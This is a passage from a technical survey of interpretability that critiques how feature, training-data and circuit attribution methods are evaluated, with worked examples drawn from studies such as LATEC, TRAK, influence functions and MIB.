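The proof is short. Suppose two features are so strongly correlated that some trained models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A complete ranking must put one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature.

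This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. If two models use the features differently, no single ranking can describe both. Correlation matters only because it makes such pairs of models common. The paper also verifies its theorems with Lean, a program that checks proofs. This guards against logical errors, but it can't show that the assumptions behind the paper's more detailed formulas hold for real models.

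Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They describe ranking a correlated pair as a coin flip, which is true if the two features are exactly interchangeable. In their simulated data, the order of correlated features differed between single models 16% to 19% of the time. Averaging attributions over 25 retrained models, which they call DASH, reduced this to between 3% and 4%. They claim less than 1% with 25 models in their summary, but their own comparison doesn't support that. For the least stable pair in a breast-cancer dataset, the order still changed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and 50 were needed to make it stable.

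Whether to average attributions across models depends on the question. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining what one model learned and explaining what models of that type tend to learn from the data. A lender that has to tell an applicant why its model rejected them needs that model's ranking, even if retraining would have produced a different one. Averaging in the attributions of 24 models the lender never used would make the explanation more stable but less accurate. An analyst who wants to know which of two correlated measurements matters more in general should average, and accept a tie if the models disagree.

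### Tuning an attribution to a metric

If no attribution suits every question, one response is to start from a metric and derive the attribution from it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) take a step in this direction in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They first argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method that is complete, assigns zero to features the model never uses, and treats sums of models consistently must equal gradient times input plus a remainder. If the model is smooth and the method responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder has an upper bound that grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. The bound is therefore not very informative for a strongly curved model that takes large images as input.

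They therefore drop completeness and build attributions from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box-shaped region of the input space and 0 outside it. Sums of such models can approximate any continuous function. Once we decide how much credit each feature gets for each box, the attribution for every other model follows:

φⱼ = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ(y)

Here μⱼ is a weighting of the input space for feature j, and it may depend on the input x. Choosing an attribution method means choosing which inputs to average the model over. One method fixes feature j at its actual value and averages over all values of the other features. For f = ab, with both features between 0 and 1, the resulting scores are a/2 for feature a and b/2 for feature b.

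Taimeskhanov and Garreau then look for the weightings that maximize one metric, recall, for linear models, where the features with large weights are known to be the important ones. Recall is the share of these features whose attribution exceeds a threshold α in size. Let mⱼ be the average input under the weighting for feature j. The attribution of feature j is then w · mⱼ, the model's output at that average input. Recall is perfect if this is at least α in size for every important feature, whatever the attributions of the unimportant features.

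That last condition means that a useless attribution can also be optimal. Suppose the model is f = x₁, so that x₂ has no effect, and α is 0.5. If both weightings have their average at (1, 1), both features get a score of 1. Recall is perfect, although the attribution doesn't distinguish x₁ from x₂. Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that degenerate solutions exist, and they also analyse precision, the share of high-scoring features that are important, which would penalise this one. They add that their result requires knowing the important features in advance, but for a deep network the attribution is usually meant to identify those features.

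## Why benchmark rankings disagree

Rankings of the same attribution methods usually differ between metrics. Different goals explain some of this, but less than Wang and Wang's argument might suggest. Some of the largest reversals occur between metrics meant to measure the same thing, and rankings also change when researchers use the same metric on a different network.

There are three possible causes, and each should leave different evidence:

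- The metrics have different target quantities. The disagreement should then be stable. If occlusion beats the gradient on one metric and loses on another, it should do so on most inputs and every time someone repeats the test.
- A metric measures its own target badly. Rankings should then shift between inputs, between repeated runs, or between replacement values that ought to be equivalent.
- The data, the model or the settings differ. Rankings should then be repeatable within each setup but change from one setup to the next, even with a single metric.

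Consistent disagreement between benchmark rankings is weaker evidence of different goals than it seems, because a metric can also be wrong in the same direction every time, like a scale that always reads two kilos too high.

The main studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. The language models were mostly BERT, its relatives and GPT-2. The studies are therefore better evidence of how disagreements arise than of how large the disagreements would be today.

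### How much the metrics disagree

Tomsett and colleagues raised the problem in 2020. According to Gevaert and colleagues, who extended the work, Tomsett's team found that scores depended heavily on details such as whether removed pixels became zeros or random noise, and whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. Tomsett's team concluded that metrics designed to measure the accuracy of attributions seem to measure different properties.

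Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations. The replacement value mattered less. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the average colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those using a blur and 0.85 with those using random noise. But for insertion, the correlation between average colour and noise was only 0.54.

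These correlations don't show that the methods keep the same ranking when the replacement value changes. Gevaert and colleagues calculated them across images, separately for each method, then averaged them. A high correlation means the same images get high scores with either replacement value, which could happen simply because the network is more confident about some images than others.

They therefore also measured whether each metric ranks the methods the same way on every image, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are random. It was fairly low for most metrics. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a metric measures accuracy, since one of the two most consistent metrics was max-sensitivity, which measures stability and gives its best score to a constant map.

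A low α could mean that the metric is noisy or that different methods really are better on different images. Repeating the metric on the same image can separate these explanations. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times for Sensitivity-n, changing only the random sets of pixels, so any variation in the scores was measurement error. The scores were much noisier than those of a variant that removes whole segments of the image, especially for large photographs.

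Text metrics disagree too. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a film-review sentence scored by four methods. LIME came last on sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked words, but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be deleted before the classifier changes its decision. Occlusion came first on sufficiency and last on the deletion metric. Different goals could explain this, since one metric keeps words and the other deletes them, but a single example can't rule out noise.

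Chan and colleagues then tested how often each of six metrics scores a real method's attribution better than random numbers. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers. With BERT, the real attribution scored better 76.7% of the time on comprehensiveness, 73.6% on sufficiency and 67.6% on the number of words needed to change the decision. The worst metric, which checks only whether removing the top word changes the decision, scored the real attribution better just 8.1% of the time, mainly because it usually produced a tie.

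An error rate of one in four on single texts is tolerable if researchers average over thousands of texts, but telling two good methods apart is harder than telling a good method from random numbers. The test can also count a difference in goals as a measurement error. Its real attributions included gradients, which can measure output sensitivity exactly and still score below a random order on comprehensiveness by chance. Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but this makes sense only for questions about removing or keeping words.

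The largest of these benchmarks is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for stability and three for how concise a map is. It uses three datasets and three network architectures for each type of data, which are images, 3D medical scans and point clouds.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics in each group agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. On images, the faithfulness metrics did so in 44% of cases and the stability metrics in 40%. For occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never did. The other rankings weren't necessarily random, since 11 metrics are a small sample, but agreement was weak. On the ResNet-50 network, the standard deviation of a method's faithfulness ranks averaged 3.35, compared with about 4 for random rankings of the 14 methods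 that work on that network.

The three conciseness metrics agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues distrust them. The metrics agree because they share a flaw. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than scattered dots.

Some of the disagreement about faithfulness clearly comes from different goals. LATEC's "sufficiency" metric checks whether inputs with similar attribution maps get the same predicted class. It has little in common with the text metric of the same name, and there is no reason to expect it to agree with a deletion test.

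### Scattered pixels

Wang and Wang's masking experiment is the clearest example of a metric measuring its target badly. A random pixel order initially scored better than Grad-CAM's ranking. Different goals can't explain this result, because a random order contains no information about the model.

Removing random pixels from the area Grad-CAM had highlighted did better still. Grad-CAM's own order removes pixels from the same area, so the difference must come mostly from how the removed pixels are arranged. The scattered specks themselves probably disturb the network. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because scattered pixels leave their neighbours visible and neighbouring pixels usually look alike.

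Researchers use the deletion test to find out which parts of the picture the model relied on. For that purpose, the effect of the specks is an error, even though masking those pixels really does lower the output.

This error favours methods whose top-ranked pixels are scattered, and LATEC's results are consistent with this. The table below gives the ranks of six methods out of 17 on image data under three metrics, Deletion, IROF and ROAD. All three remove the top-ranked parts of the image first. Deletion removes 50 pixels at a time, and IROF removes whole segments of similar pixels. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, and records accuracy instead of the score for one class.

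| Method | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| ScoreCAM | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14 | 2 | 5 |

Grad-CAM and its variants ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++ produce smooth patches. They rank near the bottom on Deletion, which removes small groups of pixels, and near the top on IROF and ROAD. Methods that score pixels individually rank near the top on Deletion, in the middle on IROF and in the bottom half on ROAD. ROAD's use of accuracy can't fully explain why its rankings differ from Deletion's, because the patchy methods also lead on IROF, which records the class score.

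Gevaert and colleagues found a similar split on all but their simplest datasets. Methods with coarse maps did well on different metrics from methods with fine-grained maps. The split followed the coarseness of the maps rather than the methods' goals. For example, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but KernelSHAP scored whole segments and behaved like Grad-CAM, while DeepSHAP scored pixels and behaved like DeepLIFT.

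However, LATEC's table doesn't show that ROAD is right. Filling a lone pixel from its neighbours nearly restores it, so removing scattered pixels may hardly change the picture. ROAD could therefore underrate methods with scattered maps, just as Deletion overrates them. The reversal suggests that at least one of the metrics is biased, but finding out which requires a separate test.

### A clash of goals that looks like a bad metric

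*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared three metrics on five tabular datasets and found little agreement among them. The study used the metrics to score Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four choices of reference input, along with random numbers.

They also checked the metrics on a logistic regression, where they could compute each feature's exact contribution (coefficient times value). They swapped these contributions between rows, starting with a few rows and ending with all of them. A good metric should give steadily worse scores as more rows receive the wrong contributions. Only one metric did, an ablation test that alters features in order of importance and records how well the model still performs.

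One of the metrics that failed, PGI, adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and records how much the output changes. It probably failed because of a difference in goals, although Barr and colleagues count the failure against it. For a linear model, an attribution scores well on PGI, as on Han and colleagues' test with added noise, if it ranks features by the size of their coefficients, whatever the features' values. An attribution from another row is based on different feature values but the same coefficients, so there is little reason to expect the PGI score to get steadily worse.

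The same explanation may apply to a strange result on a dataset of spam emails, where random numbers scored better than Integrated Gradients with the median as its reference. Most of the features are word frequencies, and most words don't appear in a given email. Integrated Gradients gives these absent words no credit because their frequency equals the median, which is zero, but adding noise to them can still change the output. The ranking changed when Barr and colleagues replaced the noise with another kind of perturbation.

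PGI rankings can also change with the number of top-ranked features the evaluator chooses to alter. Differences in goals don't explain this, and no theory guides the choice. On the spam data, one reference input was best for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41.

The third metric, bottleneck distance, rewards consensus because it measures how similar an explanation is to all the others. Its disagreement with the other two metrics therefore isn't surprising. Barr and colleagues recognise that if most of the explanations are poor, a poor one will probably rank first.

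### One metric, many networks

If researchers use only one metric, differences between metrics' goals can't explain why rankings disagree. Duan, Li and colleagues took this approach in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ran a deletion test on eight attribution methods, using six convolutional networks and four image datasets, and removed either the most or the least important pixels first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the methods.

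Two rankings counted as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. This happened in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and none of 9 when only the order of removal changed.

A correlation threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the four it passes each shift by one, the correlation falls to 0.76. Many of the rankings that Duan and colleagues call inconsistent may therefore be fairly similar. Even so, metrics with different goals can't explain the changes between networks and datasets, because the metric stayed the same.

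Random error isn't a good explanation either. Duan and colleagues repeated the test on one network at several points during its training, and the rankings barely changed after the halfway point, whereas random error would have reshuffled them. The differences between networks are therefore probably systematic, but they could still be measurement faults if specks disturb some networks more than others. Using ROAD instead of plain deletion didn't help, and none of the correlations was strong in a comparison of four test cases.

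The rankings partly reflect the methods' goals. Duan and colleagues combined the 26 rankings into one score per method, based on how often each method beats each of the others. Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. All three measure contributions, and methods that do so score well on a deletion test in a linear model. The plain gradient scored −0.05. The scores are on a log-odds scale, so gradient times input should beat the plain gradient in about 91% of cases. But layer-wise relevance propagation also measures contributions and scored −0.22, so a method's goal doesn't fully determine its score.

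Klein and colleagues say that rankings typically carry over between datasets and networks, which seems to contradict this study. Unlike this study, they compared each method's average rank across all the metrics in a group, and averaging hides large changes. For example, Integrated Gradients had average faithfulness ranks of 7, 7 and 8 on the three image datasets, although its ranks on the individual metrics ran from 1 to 13.

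Gevaert and colleagues kept the metrics separate and found that the results depended on the dataset. On most metrics, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, for 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but DeepLIFT usually won on handwritten digits. Results on the randomisation check also varied by dataset. XRAI, a method that scores regions of an image, passed on the digits but failed on other datasets.

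### Settings that change the attributions

A benchmark can also change a method's attributions before scoring them. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues kept only the positive part of every attribution, because Grad-CAM and attention maps have no negative values. They also rescaled each map. In the three-feature model from earlier, the contributions were 1, 6 and −4, which add up to the output of 3. Without the negative value, they add up to 7. LATEC's infidelity results for contribution methods therefore apply to the altered attributions, which may no longer satisfy completeness.

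LIME and KernelSHAP were also at a disadvantage because LATEC ran them with only 10 altered inputs per explanation. It divided photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a standard 224 × 224 image, and 10 measurements can't determine 196 scores. LIME's average faithfulness rank of 14.7 out of 17 on images may therefore reflect this setting more than the method itself. But LIME had the best average on point clouds, also with 10 altered inputs, so the sample size can't be the only factor. Klein and colleagues checked whether reasonable changes to the settings affected the results, but only for the five highest-ranked methods.

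### Perturbation curves with different ceilings

Even a perfect attribution can get a low comprehensiveness score, because the best possible score depends on the model. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) studied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in a model's output as features are removed one by one. On the same dataset, the highest score possible with any removal order averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

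Two linear models show why. Each has four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. If the features are removed one at a time, largest contribution first, the output after each removal is on average 0.75 below its original value in the first model and 0.90 below in the second. Both attributions are exact, but the second model relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

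Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

One equation in the paper subtracts the highest possible score in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest. After normalisation, both exact attributions score 1. They found the highest and lowest possible scores by trying every order of removal for texts of up to 12 words, and by using a beam search, as Zhou and Shah did, for longer texts. They report that normalising can change which models seem to have the most faithful explanations, and they identify eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models.

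For a single text and model, normalising can't change the ranking of attribution methods, because every method has the same limits. It can change the ranking over several texts, as in this invented example, where the lowest possible score is always 0:

| | Highest possible | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Text 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.29 |
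| Average after normalising | | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Method P ranks first before normalising and method Q ranks first afterwards, because normalising makes text 2 count as much as text 1. That is reasonable if every text matters equally. But the model's output barely changes on text 2, no matter what one removes, so normalising may also magnify noise.

The correction lets us compare models, but it doesn't address the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The limits and the scores come from the same masked texts, so if masking disturbs the model, it affects both.

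### Averaging ranks across metrics

Klein and colleagues respond to disagreement between metrics by ranking the methods on each metric and averaging the ranks. They argue that using many metrics protects against selection bias, where a researcher picks the one metric that suits a method. Averaging ranks also avoids combining scores with different units. Klein and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each method's ranks, so readers can see where the metrics conflict.

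The average rank still depends on which metrics it includes. On images, Integrated Gradients has an average faithfulness rank of 7.5 and Grad-CAM has 8.0. Without the Deletion metric, Integrated Gradients has 8.2 and Grad-CAM has 7.6, so the order reverses. At least eight of the 11 faithfulness metrics work by removing or restoring parts of the input. That kind of test therefore makes up most of the average, and adding another version of it would increase its weight.

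An average rank can also hide how much a method's rank varies between metrics. LRP Attention, a method for transformer networks, has the same average rank as Integrated Gradients, but it came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so someone choosing a method needs to know which metrics those were.

The main recommendation from LATEC is to start with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs. Klein and colleagues say it consistently ranks among the best for faithfulness and stability. It does on images, but on point clouds its average ranks were 8.0 and 7.5 out of 14, about the middle.

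Averaging metrics is defensible when they are meant to measure the same quantity and their errors are independent. For example, a deletion test can be averaged over several random draws, or over replacement values that suit the question equally well. Averaging metrics that are meant to measure different quantities isn't defensible, because the method with the best average may not be the best choice for any of the questions. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the metrics share. Duan and colleagues hope that a wider range of test cases will cancel out the effect of masked pixels, but this works only if the effect favours different methods in different cases.

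Their own leaderboard is easier to defend than LATEC's because it combines results from one type of test. But it describes how methods compare on average across 26 cases. The gap between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients means that the first should beat the second in about 56% of them, so someone with one network to explain would learn more by running the deletion test on that network.

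## Attribution to training data and to model components

Attribution methods can score things other than input features. Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it matters to a model's output on a test case. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as attention heads (units of a language model that carry information from one word to another) or the connections between them. In both fields, methods have failed tests that measured a different quantity from the one they compute, and in several cases researchers found the cause of the failure and corrected the test.

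### Removing one training example or many

Leave-one-out retraining is the training-data version of occlusion. It removes one example, trains the model again and records the change in output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x) after training without example i

Like occlusion, leave-one-out attribution overlooks redundancy. If two copies of a passage are the only places where a model could learn some fact, removing either copy changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

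The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether attributions predict the effect of removing many examples at once. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, and for each subset S they add up the attributions of the examples in it. Then

LDS = the rank correlation, across subsets, between Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ and the output for x after training on S

Suppose the output is 1 if a subset contains at least one of the two copies, and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out scores (0, 0) exactly measure the effect of removing one copy while keeping the other, but they are useless for predicting how the output varies across subsets, because they predict the same output for every subset. If each copy independently has an even chance of being included, scores of (½, ½) have a rank correlation of about 0.82 with the actual outputs, the highest that any pair of scores can achieve.

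*TRAK* (2023), which introduced a fast attribution method of the same name, evaluates attribution methods with the LDS and treats datamodels as a kind of oracle for this score. A datamodel is a linear regression, fitted to many retrained models, that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Datamodels score well, as expected, because they are fitted to the same relationship that the LDS tests.

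TRAK needs much less compute because it replaces the network with a linear approximation and compresses the gradients. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy this separation. TRAK is therefore better suited to shortlisting influential examples than to estimating the size of their effects. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

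### What influence functions approximate

Influence functions are a technique from robust statistics for estimating the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. Removing a training example z changes the loss on a test case by approximately

(1/N) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

N is the number of training examples and L is the loss, the error that training minimises. The gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H⁻¹∇L(z)/N estimates how the parameters would change if training left out z, and multiplying by the test gradient converts that into a change in test loss.

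The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has a single best solution and has reached it. This holds for logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights, but usually not for neural networks. Researchers who compared influence function estimates with the results of retraining neural networks often found a poor match, and some called the method fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

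1. **Warm-start gap.** Influence functions describe a move away from the trained parameters. Retraining starts again from the initial parameters and may reach a different solution.
2. **Proximity gap.** Practical versions add a damping term so that H can be inverted, which has the effect of penalising large moves.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** Most training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining can mix the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer.
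4. **Linearisation error.** Influence functions extrapolate along a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** Software only approximates H⁻¹.

Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the usual sense. The three gaps arise because influence functions and retraining answer different questions. Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ denotes the trained parameters, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

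(1/N) · Σᵢ D( f_θ(xᵢ), f_θˢ(xᵢ) ) − (1/N) · L(z) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The Bregman divergence D measures how far the predictions have moved from the trained network's. For squared error, D is the squared distance between the two sets of predictions. The PBRF therefore makes the network worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values.

A model with one parameter shows the difference. It predicts the same number θ for every case, its loss is squared error, and its three training targets are 4, 6 and 11. Training to the end would give their mean, 7, but we stop at 5. If we then remove the 11 and train to the end, we get the mean of 4 and 6, which is also 5. The prediction is unchanged because finishing the training raises it by 2 and leaving out the 11 lowers it by 2, so this comparison hides the influence of the 11. The PBRF, with λ set to zero,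 moves the prediction from 5 to 2, and the influence function estimates 3. They differ because the influence function is a linear approximation, and removing one example out of three is a large change for it.

Bae and colleagues used networks trained on images of handwritten digits to measure how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss under each definition. The table gives Pearson correlations. Retraining from the start uses the original initial parameters, and continued training starts from θˢ.

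| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments removed only 20 different training examples, one at a time, so the correlations with retraining are imprecise. The perceptron's correlation was −0.55, for instance, but its rank correlation was 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme examples produced the negative value. The contrast with the PBRF column is too large and consistent to be due to sampling chance. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, though, and LeNet's was only 0.52.

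Comparing influence functions with the PBRF is a meaningful test, because anyone can compute the PBRF by ordinary training, without influence functions, and the approximation could have failed. Still, a high correlation was likely, since influence functions are a linear approximation to the PBRF, and a sceptic could say that Bae and colleagues rescued a failing method by finding a goal that it meets. A more serious question is whether users want the PBRF. Bae and colleagues argue that it is useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples, which doesn't require the exact result of retraining. It would not tell a company what its model would have been like if it had never used a disputed dataset.

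Later work has adopted the PBRF as its target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) states that its estimates approximate the PBRF. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) justifies its damped formula in the same way.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes a prediction

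When a language model correctly completes "Carleton College is located in the following country", a user may want to find the training text behind the answer. That could mean text that states the fact, or text that made the model more likely to give it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested the two separately. (They call the first "attribution" and the second "influence".)

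In one study, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and 5,415 facts were used as queries. Mean reciprocal rank measured how well a method finds text that states the fact. A query scores 1 if the top result states the fact, ½ if the second result is the first to do so, and so on.

They measure influence with the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, measure the change in the probability of the correct answer, and average this change over the top ten passages. Computing the LDS would have required training many models from scratch, which is impractical at this scale.

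They compared two ordinary search methods, BM25 and Gecko, with two gradient methods, TRAK and their own TrackStar. BM25 matches words, and Gecko compares numerical representations of the meaning of texts. Neither uses the model being explained. In the results below, the first two columns are for a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and the last two are for all of C4.

| Method | States the fact (Wikipedia) | Tail-patch (Wikipedia) | States the fact (C4) | Tail-patch (C4) |
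|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The search methods are clearly better at finding text that states a fact, while TrackStar is better at finding text that changes the prediction. Better searching would not remove this conflict, because even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact had a tail-patch score of only +0.52%.

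Many of TrackStar's top passages support an answer without stating it. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for a question about Cadillac.

TRAK failed both tests, including the one for influence, which it is meant to estimate, so a difference in goals can't explain its result. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with only 300 distractors per fact, but it failed in the much larger search. They attribute this mainly to the output whose gradient TRAK uses and to the fact that it doesn't rescale gradients to equal length, which lets passages with large gradients dominate.

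The tail-patch score inherently favors gradient methods, since the effect of a small training step depends on how well the gradients of the passage and the query align. This bias can't fully explain TrackStar's lead, because on C4 a plain product of the gradients scored +0.04%, well below BM25, and rescaling the gradients to equal length raised this to +1.95%. The score also measures the effect of one more training step on a finished model, so a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little further effect.

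The passages that serve the two goals overlap more as models improve. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on such passages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a search method is still the better choice for finding a source to cite, while TrackStar is better for trying to change the model's answer.

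### Circuits and the choice of ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a particular task within a network. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting the activations there so that they no longer carry information about the input. The circuit is "faithful" if the model behaves as before.

The best-known example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. They reported that the circuit alone preserved 87% of the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names.

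*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that that figure depends heavily on how the test is run. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when they took replacement activations from a single other sentence rather than an average over many, and when they ablated components at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies.

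The score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the real data, the second method gave substantially higher scores, and some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own preference is close to zero.

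Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections when the circuit is defined as a set of connections, and ablating only at particular word positions when the circuit is specific to those positions. The best replacement activation, however, depends on the research question. Setting activations to zero also destroys information that every sentence in the dataset shares, such as the fact that a name should come next, while replacing them with their average over similar sentences preserves it. Zeros are therefore suitable if the circuit should include the mechanism for determining that a name is needed. If that step is taken as given, averages are more suitable.

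Miller and colleagues used this distinction to correct an earlier comparison. Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on tiny networks compiled from known programs, and none fully recovered the "true" circuit. But they had defined the true circuit by setting activations to zero, while the algorithms measured which connections matter when activations are replaced with those from another input. One network used a connection that carried only word positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with another input's therefore preserves this information, while setting them to zero destroys it, so the algorithms correctly left the connection out. Two of the algorithms also scored components, although the true circuit was defined as a set of connections. After Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three algorithms recovered the circuits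 perfectly.

### Supporting a behaviour or reproducing the model

Circuit researchers also disagree about whether a circuit should include components that make the model worse at its task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, note that people use "faithfulness" for both versions. They start from the usual definition:

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

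Here m is the model's preference for the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They then compute f for circuits of increasing size, where k is the fraction of connections included, and summarise the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help with the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards reproducing the full model, including its faults, and 0 is best.

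In an example network, component A adds 4 to the preference for the right answer, B adds 1 and C subtracts 2, for a total of 3. We can add the components to the circuit in order of their signed scores or their absolute scores. The table averages over the three circuit sizes instead of computing the integrals.

| Order of adding | f after each step | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, B, C | 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
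| Absolute: A, C, B | 1.33, 0.67, 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Ranking by signed score works better on CPR, while ranking by absolute value works better on CMD, even though both rankings use the same exact scores. Mueller and colleagues therefore use signed scores to build circuits for CPR and absolute values for CMD.

The best method can change with the metric. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, a method that scores individual neurons with integrated gradients had the best CPR, 1.87, but a CMD of 0.33. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's activation, had the best CMD, 0.09, but a CPR of 1.00. On the name task in GPT-2, a method trained to keep the model's behaviour unchanged almost tied for the best CMD at 0.03, with a CPR of 0.97. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had the same CMD but a CPR of 1.85. One would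 expect a CPR close to 1 from a method designed to match the model rather than outperform it.

These reversals are not typical. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both metrics, so a user who hasn't chosen a goal could reasonably start with it.

The type of ablation also mattered. The benchmark replaces activations with those from a specific altered prompt. On the name task in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same replacement and 0.29 when it used average activations. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by replacing connections one at a time, gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where the best gradient estimate scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the effects of single replacements may poorly predict the effect of replacing many connections together. They also ran this slow method on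 fewer examples.

A later competition on the benchmark ranked circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Explaining the same output

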